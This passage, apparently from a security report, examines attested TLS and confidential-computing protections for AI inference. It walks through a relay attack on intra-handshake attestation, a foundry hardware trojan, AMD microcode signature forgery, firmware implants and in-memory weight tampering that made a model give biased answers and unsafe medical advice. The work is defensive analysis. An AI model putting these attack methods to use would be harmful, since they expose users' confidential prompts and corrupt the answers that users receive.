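An attacker with a copy of that private key can provide the same proof. The attacker forwards the hospital's challenge to the real CVM, returns the resulting report to the hospital, and signs the handshake with the stolen key. The hospital's program then establishes session keys with the attacker and sends the doctor's note. The attacker reads the note and passes it to the real CVM over a second connection, so the discharge letter returns as usual.

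Sardar, Dubeyko and their co-authors tested seven ways to tie the report to the connection:

- the random number the client sends in every TLS handshake;
- a separate random challenge for the attestation;
- an "early exporter", a value TLS derives before the two sides have agreed on a secret;
- the server's public key;
- the challenge and the early exporter together;
- the challenge and the public key together;
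- the challenge, the early exporter and the public key together.

All seven failed in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break it. The basic reason, according to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), is that nothing in these designs ties the report to the particular TLS connection. The methods that use the server's public key also depend on the private key staying secret.

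The sixth method was the most widely used. It appeared in Cocos AI version 0.8.2, in Contrast by Edgeless Systems, in sample code from the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group), and in an updated specification for Meta's Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI features. Meta had earlier used the first method. Trail of Bits reviewed the security of Meta's system but did not find the relay attack, which Sardar attributes to a lack of formal methods such as ProVerif.

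### How serious the relay flaw is

The relay flaw in Cocos AI, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5. The attacker must first extract the temporary TLS key, which requires physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) also rates the attack as highly complex and lists no complete workaround.

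An attacker who can extract a key from a CVM can often read prompts from the same memory. The relay is still useful because a brief theft gives the attacker access to later connections until the server stops using the key. The attacker can also carry out the rest of the attack from another machine.

Some keys might leak without an attack on the TEE. Sardar and colleagues give as possible causes software bugs, copied virtual machines that repeat the same random numbers, and a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors. A random-number instruction on those processors could report success even when the values it returned were not random enough. A key generated from those values could be guessable, but nobody has publicly demonstrated guessing a TLS key this way in an attested service.

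The same draft compares the score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9 and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative. Fabricked's score leaves out the loss of confidentiality, and TEE.fail and WireTap have no score because the chip vendors consider them out of scope.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, but its distinction is correct. Operators can replace the protocol without replacing their servers, though the hospital's notes remain exposed until they do.

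### The vendors' replies and the IETF

The researchers told Cocos AI about the relay attack in October 2025. The company acknowledged it in December, described it publicly in February 2026 and issued an advisory in March. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* names the company's own product as vulnerable, along with Private Processing, Contrast and the consortium's sample code.

The consortium archived its code in July, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory a week later. In September, Privasys, another maker of software for protected servers, archived its vulnerable code and moved attestation to after the handshake. Sardar and his co-authors still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable that month.

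The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS, has a working group on the problem. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that ties attestation to an authenticated TLS connection and allows a fresh report for each connection. Researchers are to analyse the protocol formally while the group writes it. By late September 2026, the group had adopted only a description of use cases, according to the IETF's list of the group's documents. The competing protocols were still proposals from individuals.

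The main disagreement is about when to attest. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing it during the handshake. An earlier proposal of this kind was withdrawn in July, and the new version adds a later step for repeat checks. Sardar and his co-authors argue that the later step may stop relays but makes attestation during the handshake an unnecessary complication. Sardar also co-wrote the main rival proposal, so he has a stake in the outcome. His group has published its models for the original relay flaw, so others can check that part of the argument.

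*Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar and Jones, 2026) describes the rival proposal, which attests after the handshake. The two sides first open a connection with a normal certificate. They then derive a value from that connection's shared secret and use the value to authenticate the report. An attacker in the middle has two connections with two different secrets, so a report made for one fails on the other. The client must wait until this check is complete before sending the prompt.

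Web pages cannot tie an attestation to the TLS connection because browsers do not give them access to the necessary TLS values. The method also fails when a proxy ends the TLS connection before it reaches the CVM, as many cloud front ends do. Many projects therefore add a second layer of encryption inside the first, and the attestation has to be tied to that inner layer.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) takes another approach, which needs no changes to the application. In a TLS key exchange, the server picks a secret number *y* and sends *Y* = *g*^*y*. The client picks *x* and sends *g*^*x*. Both then compute *g*^*xy* and derive the session keys from it. The system puts a hash of *Y* into the report, and the client compares it with the *Y* it received.

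An attacker who substitutes a different *Y* fails the comparison, and one who forwards the real *Y* cannot compute the session keys because they do not know *y*. Sardar and his co-authors maintain that a binding needs a shared secret to prevent relays, and *Y* is public. But *y* is new for each connection, so a stolen signing key alone would not be enough for the attack described above.

### What the measurement leaves out

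An operator can sometimes change what a program does without changing its measurement. Suppose the inference program reads a settings file when it starts, and one line in that file controls whether prompts are logged. If the measurement covers the program but not the file, the operator can turn on logging and the report will show the same measurement. The signatures will still be valid, and tying the report to the connection won't reveal the change.

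In August 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed a related flaw in Contrast, which generates policies meant to control which packaged programs, or images, a protected server may run. According to the title of the company's advisory, these policies did not detect every swapped image. The flaw's severity score was at least 9 out of 10, higher than the relay flaw's.

Large files cause the same problem on a bigger scale. An AI program may read data from outside the CVM's protected memory long after startup, and the operator can alter that data at any time. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system hashes data as the program uses it and adds the result to the signed report. Doing so slowed common operations by less than 11%.

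Providers often leave details out of the measurement deliberately. If the hash included every server's hostname, the provider would have to publish a different fingerprint for each server. But a client that doesn't check the hostname in some other way can be diverted to the wrong server. It is safer to put any setting that affects prompts inside the measured software, and to have the program reject values it doesn't recognise. The provider then has to publish a new fingerprint whenever it changes such a setting.

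Even a complete measurement is of little use if nobody outside the cloud company can reproduce it. Some clouds run a paravisor, a layer of software between the CVM's operating system and the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues note that outsiders need the paravisor's source code to compute the expected hash, and that Microsoft Azure's paravisor was not open source before a version called OpenHCL. Without the source code, customers must trust the cloud company's account of what that part of the hash represents.

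### Checking where the machine is

A client can reduce the risk from borrowed and diverted reports by accepting only machines in a known cloud. Each Intel CPU has a unique identifier, the PPID, and the attestation report contains an encrypted or derived form of it. Only Intel has the key to decrypt it. Rezabek and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep lists of their processors' identifiers, so that a client can reject any machine outside those companies' clouds.

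The user then has to trust the cloud company to keep an honest list and guard its buildings. Rezabek and colleagues argue that this requires no extra trust, because the user already depends on the company for physical security. That is true for a hospital that trusts its cloud company, but the list doesn't protect users from a dishonest operator, whose own machines are all on it.

A PPID can also reveal more than the user wants to disclose, because all CVMs on one processor share it. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could show a machine belongs to an approved cloud without revealing which machine it is. If the operator moves a CVM to another processor, the client has to check again.

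*TEE Anchor* offers an organisation's endorsement of its machines as a defence against diversion and relay attacks too. The argument assumes that a diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically. Mior and Skyfall undermine this assumption because an intruder in a well-guarded data centre could use them to obtain data or keys through software. An endorsement is therefore a poor substitute for tying the report to the connection.

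An allow-list of individual CPUs is stricter. A client could accept only 200 named processors, and the list's keeper could remove one as soon as there was evidence of tampering. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing such lists or location checks. The user has to trust whoever chooses the chips and has to get a genuine copy of the list. Keeping the list current also takes considerable work for a large AI service that constantly adds and replaces servers.

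Tying the report to the connection requires the least new trust in an organisation. The user relies on the protocol's design, the TLS software and the secrecy of the keys inside the CVM. This tie prevents someone else's machine from replacing the one the client checked, but it does not show who can open the checked machine.

The hospital would need both kinds of check, and they would still cover only part of the server. A PPID identifies only the processor, so altering the memory modules or other chips on the board before delivery would leave it unchanged.

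## Tampering before the server is installed

Several companies, often in different countries, handle a server before the operator switches it on. Neither an attestation report nor a list of approved processors can show whether one of those companies altered the rest of the machine. An attacker who changes a chip's design can affect every machine that uses the chip, but cannot choose whose prompts those machines will process. Tampering with a server during delivery lets the attacker target a particular buyer, but only by working with finished parts.

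### Design and fabrication

A chip vendor's engineers first describe the circuit in a specialised programming language, add blocks licensed from other companies, and use software bought from suppliers to turn the result into a layout of transistors. An insider at any of the companies involved could add a weakness. Allegations that AI chips contain remote shut-off features, which NVIDIA denies, also concern this stage. Simulation and code review reveal departures from the specification, but a tester has no reason to try the one input that sets off a secret function. A weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake would serve an attacker best, because a vendor that finds it will usually fix it without looking for a culprit.

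AMD and NVIDIA don't own chip factories, so they send their chip layouts to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan. Foundry staff could alter the masks, the stencils used to print the circuit onto silicon. The main worry is a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit that stays inactive until a particular event triggers it.

*A2* (2016) describes a hardware trojan that Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan built. They took the role of a foundry employee who receives the finished layout of the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, and can add circuitry only in the empty space between its components. The trigger is a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1, the capacitor takes a little charge from it. In normal use the wire switches rarely, and the charge leaks away in between. A program that repeats an unusual operation quickly enough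 fills the capacitor, and the trojan then forces one bit in the processor to a new value. The team chose the bit that records whether the running program has the operating system's privileges, so an ordinary program could take over the machine.

The team had the chip manufactured, and the attack worked. None of the standard test programs they ran triggered it, and the smallest version needs only one extra logic gate. But the OR1200 is tiny compared with a server processor, where the attacker would have to find the right bit among billions of transistors. The attacker also has to run the triggering program. On a server dedicated to one AI model, outsiders normally send only prompts, so they would need an accomplice or a trigger that a prompt can activate.

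### Why inspecting a finished chip is hard

To look for a trojan, an inspector grinds down the chip until the transistors are visible, photographs them with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One group secretly made 40 changes to the design files, and the other found 37 of the resulting mismatches with the chips. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the small blocks of transistors that make up a digital circuit.

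That is a good result for those chips, but it would be much harder to repeat on a modern GPU. NVIDIA's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors and uses a far finer manufacturing process. At the same rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms to examine.

The inspection also destroys the chip, so the operator cannot use the chips it checks. Sampling still works fairly well against an altered mask, because every chip printed from it carries the trojan, but it is nearly useless against an attacker who swaps a few chips later. The comparison requires the design files, which vendors keep secret. Gloria Z, writing about using TEEs to verify agreements on AI, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem.

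Attestation does not detect a trojan in a chip, because the chip still holds the vendor's genuine key and signs correct reports about the software it runs.

### Packaging and board assembly

A packaging plant cuts the finished wafer into chips, mounts each GPU beside its memory and tests the assembly. A worker there could substitute a chip, or copy secret keys if the vendor writes them to the chip at this stage and the equipment exposes them. X-rays and electrical tests can reveal a crude substitution.

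*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists counterfeit chips in global distribution channels among the threats to AI hardware. Most counterfeiters want to sell a cheap part at the price of an expensive one. A fake GPU would fail attestation because it has no key certified by NVIDIA. But a server also contains power regulators, flash memory and other small parts that usually have no such key, so the operator has to judge them by how they look and behave.

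A contract manufacturer then solders these parts onto the motherboard. Its staff or a subcontractor's could add a component or replace a flash chip that holds firmware. The buyer can compare photographs and X-rays of each board with those of a reference board, as Apple does for its AI servers. This should reveal an extra part, but a replacement in identical packaging is much harder to spot.

An implant at this stage can be inexpensive. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 of equipment to solder a $2 chip onto a Cisco firewall, and the chip gave him administrator access when the firewall started. He altered a small firewall in his basement, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a modified server would pass a large buyer's inspection.

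### Firmware beneath the operating system

Firmware is easier to alter than a chip or a board, because the attacker can copy the same change to thousands of machines. It also runs early. The processor starts with code in its read-only memory, then runs the BIOS, and then the operating system's kernel and the hypervisor, so a malicious BIOS can change the later software or hide from it. Network cards, drives and GPUs have their own firmware. Each supplier's staff, the factory workers who load the firmware, and whoever runs the update servers all have access to some of it.

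The baseboard management controller (BMC), which technicians use to manage a server remotely, is a useful place for an implant. It works even when the rest of the server is switched off, and reinstalling the server's operating system does not affect it. NVIDIA, whose own DGX H100 servers depend on BMCs, warns that they often run outside normal security monitoring and rely on third-party firmware, and that an attacker who compromises one can keep access in ways that are difficult or even impossible to detect.

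On an ordinary server, an implanted controller could install a malicious BIOS that copies prompts from memory. A CVM should prevent that as long as the processor's protections hold. But attacks such as Fabricked and Mior require both a modified BIOS and control of the hypervisor, and an implant could supply the BIOS.

*Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes two flaws that can let such an implant pass a signature check. Supermicro's controller checks a new firmware image by hashing the regions listed in a table inside the image and comparing the result with a signed value. An attacker could add a false table that pointed to an untouched copy of the original firmware, so the hash would match even though the controller ran different code. One flaw came from an incomplete fix for an earlier problem that NVIDIA had found. To exploit the flaws, an attacker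 needs administrator access to the controller or control of a server that distributes updates.

A previous customer can also tamper with a server before the next customer rents it. In 2019 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, demonstrated an attack it called Cloudborne on an IBM server rented as a whole machine. Its researchers altered the firmware of the server's management controller and returned the server. When they rented it again, IBM's cleaning process had removed an account they had added, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by rewriting the controller's firmware between customers. Companies that rent out whole GPU servers need to do the same, since a customer could otherwise leave an implant that affects the next one.

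The best check is to read the flash chip with separate equipment and compare its contents with the supplier's signed image. The firmware version reported by the controller is weak evidence, because malicious firmware can report whatever version the operator expects. Some servers have a separate security chip that checks the firmware before it starts, although one of the Supermicro flaws could bypass this check.

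### AMD's microcode signature

Even a processor that has not been physically altered can accept malicious code if it fails to check updates properly. Microcode is the layer inside a processor that translates a program's instructions into operations on the circuits. AMD can change it after sale through a signed update. The update is lost when the power goes off, so the BIOS or operating system has to load it again at each start.

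In *Zen and the Art of Microcode Hacking* (2025), Google's security researchers reported that they could forge microcode updates. Each update carries a public key. The processor hashes that key, compares the hash with a value stored in the chip, and then uses the key to check the update's signature. This check is safe only if nobody can find a different key with the same hash.

AMD used a function called AES-CMAC as the hash. It processes data in 16-byte blocks, combining each block *m*ᵢ with the previous result and encrypting it under a secret key *K*:

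*T*ᵢ = Enc(*K*, *T*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *m*ᵢ)

Anyone who knows *K* can run the calculation backwards. To force the result after a block to be *T*ᵢ, they set that block to

*m*ᵢ = Dec(*K*, *T*ᵢ) ⊕ *T*ᵢ₋₁

An attacker can therefore choose most of a new public key and use one block to make its hash match AMD's. The researchers extracted *K* from an old processor and found that it was an example key from a US government standard, which AMD had reused for several processor generations. They then generated matching public keys until they found one whose private key they could calculate, which let them sign any update. In a demonstration, they made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

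The attack requires administrator rights on the host, which a malicious operator has. A supplier who had altered the BIOS could also load forged microcode at every start. AMD acknowledged that the flaw could defeat SEV-SNP's protection. It replaced the hash function and gave customers a fix in December 2024, before the flaw became public in February 2025, and later extended the fix to Zen 5 processors. A client can check the attestation report to confirm that a server has the fixed version. Nothing suggests that anyone at AMD chose the example key maliciously, but an insider at the design stage would want this kind of weakness because it affected every chip in the range and examining the chips under a microscope would not have revealed it.

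### Changing a model's answers

A hardware attacker can also alter what a model tells its users. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes the GPUHammer experiment, in which flipping a single bit in one weight drastically reduced the model's accuracy. Osborne reports a drop from 80% to 0.1%. The bit was in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its size. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which then dominates the calculation. Users would notice such a model at once, so this attack is better suited to sabotaging a service than to misleading people.

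Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated a subtler attack in October 2026, which changes the model after it has loaded. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as a test of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without alerting normal security tools. Operators can check the weights when they read them from disk, but a sufficiently privileged component can alter the copy in memory afterwards, according to the Eclypsium report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

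The team ran the attack on an NVIDIA computing platform. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the attacker needs access to either the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. A DPU can read and write the server's memory directly. By altering weights, the researchers made a model give a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second case, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. A Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), puts the time needed at under a minute. According to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), the Eclypsium report also suggests that an attacker could bias a coding model towards insecure code.

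The main limit of the demonstration is that it assumed the attacker already had access to the DPU or BMC. Kalaycı reports that the attack also requires someone to have switched off certain security settings. NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protections block this route. A CVM with a protected GPU should block it too, because the hardware stops outside devices from writing to the private memory of the CVM and the GPU. The experiment shows what an implant could do on a poorly protected server, but not how an attacker would install it or how many servers are exposed.

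Both companies have a commercial interest in this threat. Eclypsium sells monitoring for AI infrastructure and joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025. NVIDIA sells DPUs with software that examines a server's memory for signs of attack, which requires much the same privileged access that makes a compromised DPU dangerous. These interests are a reason to be cautious about claims that the threat is widespread. They cast less doubt on the technical result, which two outside specialists reviewed for CNN and found credible.

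Steering answers on one subject also requires some knowledge of the model. An attacker can study an open-weight model and prepare the changes in advance, but with a closed model they would first have to obtain the weights. It may be easier to alter the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions to the model and is also stored in memory, as text.

### Interception in transit

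The best evidence of tampering before installation concerns shipping. Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide* (2014) published an internal US National Security Agency (NSA) document from June 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants and sent them on. Photographs show staff opening a Cisco box. In one case, an implant contacted the NSA after several months and gave it a way into the target's network.

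A separate NSA catalogue, published by *Der Spiegel* in December 2013, included an implant called DEITYBOUNCE for the BIOS of Dell PowerEdge servers. Together, the documents show that a state could open shipments and had firmware implants for standard servers. They do not mention AI services, which barely existed in their present form then.

Interception suited the NSA because it knew who had ordered each device. A ministry or defence contractor that buys a rack of GPUs for its own use is similarly exposed today. A large cloud company receives thousands of servers, so an attacker would have to alter many of them or the firmware they share. Someone with access to a shipment could also fit a memory interposer, although an operator who opens the case is more likely to find an interposer than a changed BIOS.

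Cisco responded by offering to ship sensitive customers' equipment to unrelated addresses, so that an interceptor would not know the real buyer. Checking seals and weighing the equipment can reveal clumsy tampering. Rewriting all the firmware on arrival removes many implants, if the old firmware does not control the rewrite.

### The Supermicro dispute

The evidence for implants added at the factory is much weaker. In their October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* article *The Big Hack*, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported that Chinese military operatives had placed tiny chips on server motherboards made for Supermicro. They wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple, and cited 17 unnamed people who confirmed parts of the account.

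Supermicro, Amazon and Apple issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined a sample of Supermicro's boards and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, one of the few specialists named in the article, said the article's details closely matched hypothetical examples he had given the reporters. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

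The episode is best treated as an unconfirmed allegation. The number of sources is a reason to take the reports seriously, and companies and governments can have motives to deny a breach. But an implanted chip is a physical object that its owner can photograph and others can examine, and eight years later nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Elkins's firewall shows that the attack is technically possible, but that does not make it likely that this one happened.

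### Which stages suit which attacker

An implant that steals data also has to send it out without attracting attention. If it can hide one megabit per second in normal traffic, it can send about 20 thousand-word prompts per second, but a terabyte of model weights would take 93 days. An implant that alters answers needs no outgoing traffic once the change is in place, although the attacker may need a way to send it instructions.

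The ratings below are judgements about a well-funded state, the only attacker for whom most of these stages make sense.

| Stage | Prompts | Weights | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Low; a believable bug could weaken many servers | Low | Very low |
| Fabrication | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Packaging | Low, unless it yields signing keys | Low, unless it yields signing keys | Very low |
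| Board assembly | Low | Low | Low |
| Firmware loading | Moderate | Moderate, but slow to extract | Low to moderate |
| Shipping | Moderate for a known buyer, low for a large cloud | Moderate for a known buyer | Low to moderate for a known buyer |

Firmware is the most plausible route for most purposes. Malicious firmware costs little to copy, survives replacement of the operating system and can be in place before the buyer starts monitoring the machine. A criminal group might also be able to install it by breaking into a supplier's update server or renting a machine before its next customer does. Tampering during chip fabrication is the least plausible route, because the attacker must spend heavily on one change, wait months for the chips and then find a way to trigger the change on the right server.

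Even a state would often find it cheaper to recruit an administrator or attack the host's software after installation. Geller describes the host machine as the easiest target for changing a model's behaviour. Tampering before installation makes more sense when the server will be in a guarded building with few connections to the outside.

The hospital rents capacity in a large cloud, so an attacker can't easily target it with an altered shipment. A more practical concern is malicious firmware from a compromised supplier or a previous customer. The hospital can ask whether the cloud company verifies and rewrites the firmware on every controller when a server arrives, and again before another customer gets the machine.

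## Why trust gathers in a few chip vendors

An operator can rewrite all of a server's firmware on arrival, but this does not change the secret keys inside the processors. A client that checks an attestation report relies on the company that created or certified those keys. Only a handful of companies create or certify keys for the chips that run large AI models, and customers cannot substitute an authority of their own.

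### From the chip's key to the vendor's certificate

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes three levels of keys. AMD has a root key for almost every line of server processors, and that key signs the certificate of an intermediate key. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's key, which the chip uses to sign its attestation reports. A client that trusts the root can check everything below it. The root's certificate is valid for 25 years, and each chip's certificate is valid for seven.

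Each AMD chip has a different signing key for every combination of firmware versions, and AMD creates the certificate for a key only when someone requests it. Anyone can make a request over the internet by sending the chip's identifier and version numbers. According to a page on the IETF's wiki, a single web address handles these requests for the whole world. Operators can request certificates for firmware that AMD has not yet released, so that they can install an update without delay.

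These details suggest that AMD can calculate its customers' signing keys. On the older processors, three of the version numbers run from 0 to 127 and a fourth runs from 0 to 255, so each chip has about 537 million possible combinations (128³ × 256). The service issues certificates without contacting the chip, and AMD is very unlikely to have recorded half a billion public keys for every processor it sold. It most likely keeps a copy of the secret from which each chip derives its keys. Someone who obtained those secrets could sign reports as any real AMD server without physical access to it.

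Cloud companies can request their own certificates and key material from AMD, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), but these certificates still chain to an AMD root certificate.

Intel's chain has an extra step. A small Intel-signed program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, holds a key that Intel certifies. It uses this key to certify the quoting enclave's key, which signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues point out that attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on this program, so the key they extracted through the memory bus let them forge reports for both. A customer who moved from SGX to TDX because of SGX's security record would get a different kind of isolation but still depend on the same program for attestation.

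NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each GPU and runs the authority that certifies it. According to Gloria Z., the GPU uses this identity to generate an attestation key, and a root of trust on the chip measures the firmware.

Apple and Google design chips and run the services that use them. In the servers Apple builds itself, each chip has a secret in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. Apple says nobody outside the chip ever sees this secret. After inspecting a server, Apple issues a certificate for keys based on the secret, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server that lacks this certificate. Google has published much less about how its TPU accelerators prove their identity. A TPU also needs a CPU beside it, and if that CPU comes from AMD, the user depends on AMD's certificates as well as Google's.

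| Chip designer | Key in the chip | Certified by | Service usually run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Held by one enclave that serves both SGX and TDX | Intel | Other companies |
| AMD | One per chip and combination of firmware versions | AMD | Other companies |
| NVIDIA | Identity key fused into the GPU | NVIDIA | Other companies |
| Apple | Based on a secret in the Secure Enclave | Apple | Apple |
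| Google (TPU) | Few published details | Google | Google |

### Vouching for a machine that does not exist

Suppose someone gains control of a vendor's certificate authority. They generate a key pair on a laptop and have the authority certify it as belonging to a new processor with the latest firmware. They then write a report containing the hospital's random challenge, the published measurement of its AI service and a public key of their own, and sign it with the certified key. Every signature is valid, although no protected processor took part. More generally, Gloria Z writes that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify one, can in principle produce valid reports for any software without having the chip.

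A thief with one server's key has to reuse that server's identity, but someone who controls the authority can invent a new identity for each victim. They can also copy the identifier of a real server in a well-guarded data centre, so checking only identifiers against a list of approved processors won't stop them.

The forger must also divert requests to the false machine. With Intel, AMD or NVIDIA chips, the company that controls the routing usually doesn't hold the root key. With Apple's or Google's chips, an attacker might have to infiltrate only one company. But Apple and Google can keep track of where each of their chips should be, which a vendor with thousands of customers generally cannot do.

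### How few vendors there are

NVIDIA's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). Such figures are estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks six chip designers, including China's Huawei and Cambricon, warns that companies mostly do not disclose exact sales.

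Google's chips are becoming more common. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Together, these chips had as much computing power as 2 million NVIDIA H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

AMD had a 35.5% share of server CPUs in the same quarter, according to Mercury Research figures that Lilly (2026) reports in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*. The count appears to cover only x86 chips, the type Intel and AMD make, which would leave Intel with nearly all of the other 64.5%.

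Many servers now use processors based on Arm designs instead. Arm says its architecture has passed 50% of the market among the largest cloud companies (Wang 2026, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*). Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, attributes much of Arm's growth to GPU clusters. These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked together with Mercury's.

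Arm's growth hasn't added a third independent company that certifies CPUs. Arm licenses its technology, and the company that makes the processor decides which keys it contains. Amazon, Google and Microsoft make Arm processors for their own clouds, so the cloud operator is also the chip vendor. NVIDIA makes Arm processors for its GPU racks, so a customer using those racks depends on NVIDIA for both the CPU and the GPU.

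There are few vendors partly because server processors are so expensive to design. The key also has to be in the chip before other people can tamper with it, so a newcomer would struggle to offer certificates for processors that Intel or AMD made.

Most of the hardware also belongs to a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google had the most, largely because of its TPUs. Companies of this size can demand information from a chip vendor that a smaller customer such as a hospital would never get.

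The hospital can't install its own protection either. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assessed 50 defences for hosted language models and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's cooperation. The provider chooses the chips, so the hospital can either accept the chip vendor's certificates or use another provider.

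### Adding up the risk

Suppose the hospital's client accepts servers with either Intel or AMD processors, always with NVIDIA GPUs, and each of the three vendors has an independent 2% chance per year of a compromise serious enough to expose prompts. The 2% is an illustration, because nobody has enough data to estimate the real figure.

If a failure at any one vendor is enough, the prompts stay safe only in a year when none of the three fails. The yearly risk is

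1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059, or 5.9%.

If the attacker needs all three vendors to fail in the same year, the risk is

0.02³ = 0.000008, or 0.0008%.

That is more than 7,000 times lower, but it depends heavily on the failures being independent. Now add a 1% yearly chance of an event that compromises all three vendors at once. The risk when all three must fail becomes

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.000008) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

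| What exposes the prompt | Independent failures only | With a 1% shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Any one vendor fails | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| All three vendors fail | 0.0008% | About 1% |

With the shared event included, making each vendor safer hardly changes the bottom row. Halving every vendor's own risk would reduce the total from 1.0008% to 1.0001%, and adding a fourth vendor would achieve little more. The shared event could be government pressure on several companies or a problem at a common supplier, such as TSMC. Vendors can also make the same mistake separately. Intel and AMD both chose deterministic memory encryption, which made both vulnerable to TEE.fail.

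Today's protected AI servers carry the higher risk, because the CPU and the GPU both handle the prompt in plaintext. An attacker with Intel's signing authority can forge the CPU's report and pair it with a report from a genuine GPU. A dishonest operator with NVIDIA's signing authority could certify a fake GPU and attach it to a genuine CVM, which would then encrypt the prompt to a key the operator knows. The second vendor therefore gives attackers another target without providing a check on the first.

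On these assumptions, a server with an NVIDIA GPU and a CPU from another vendor has a yearly risk of 4.0%. A rack in which NVIDIA makes both chips has a yearly risk of 2%, provided that protecting two kinds of chip does not make NVIDIA more likely to fail.

Sharing a secret among many machines also means that an attacker can obtain it by compromising any one of them. Secret Network, a blockchain service that relied on SGX, gave all its validators (the machines that run the network) the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They did this without using the Intel key they had already stolen.

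To get the lower risk, a service would have to prevent any single vendor's hardware from ever having enough information to read the prompt. One way is to split the computation between machines from different vendors, but this is still slow for large models.

A cheaper partial measure is to have two organisations certify the same machine. If the client requires both Intel's certificate and the cloud company's signature on the processor's key, someone who has stolen only Intel's root key cannot create a fake that the client would accept. Gloria Z likewise suggests using more keys to spread trust over several parties. Dual certification does not protect against a design flaw, because a genuine but vulnerable Intel processor would pass both checks.

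### Arguments for relying on a few vendors

If any single failure can expose the prompt, each additional vendor increases the risk. Adding a second brand of processor may give a customer more choice in a crisis, but a client that accepts either brand is easier to deceive in the meantime.

A widely used design also gets more attention from researchers. The seven named attacks on SEV-SNP in fourteen months led to fixes, even though they look bad for AMD. If the same researchers had to divide their time among ten incompatible designs, more flaws would probably go unreported.

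Patching is easier as well, because every server maker that uses a processor can build on the same firmware release. With ten vendors, client programs would have to track ten sets of version numbers.

It is harder to judge how much a vendor's reputation protects its customers. Reputation gives a company a strong reason not to deliberately certify false machines, but seems to give it less incentive to prevent flaws. Five of the seven attacks on SEV-SNP were public by the end of September 2026, yet AMD's share of server processors reached a record that quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports that total server CPU sales grew by 20% in a year.

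Most buyers choose processors for speed, price and availability, so these figures are weak evidence of what customers think of SEV-SNP. But they suggest that a vendor can have a bad year for security without losing sales.

### When a vendor loses its customers' trust

The argument about scrutiny is weaker for closed designs, such as Intel's internal network and NVIDIA's firmware. Outside researchers can examine only a little of these designs, no matter how many people use them.

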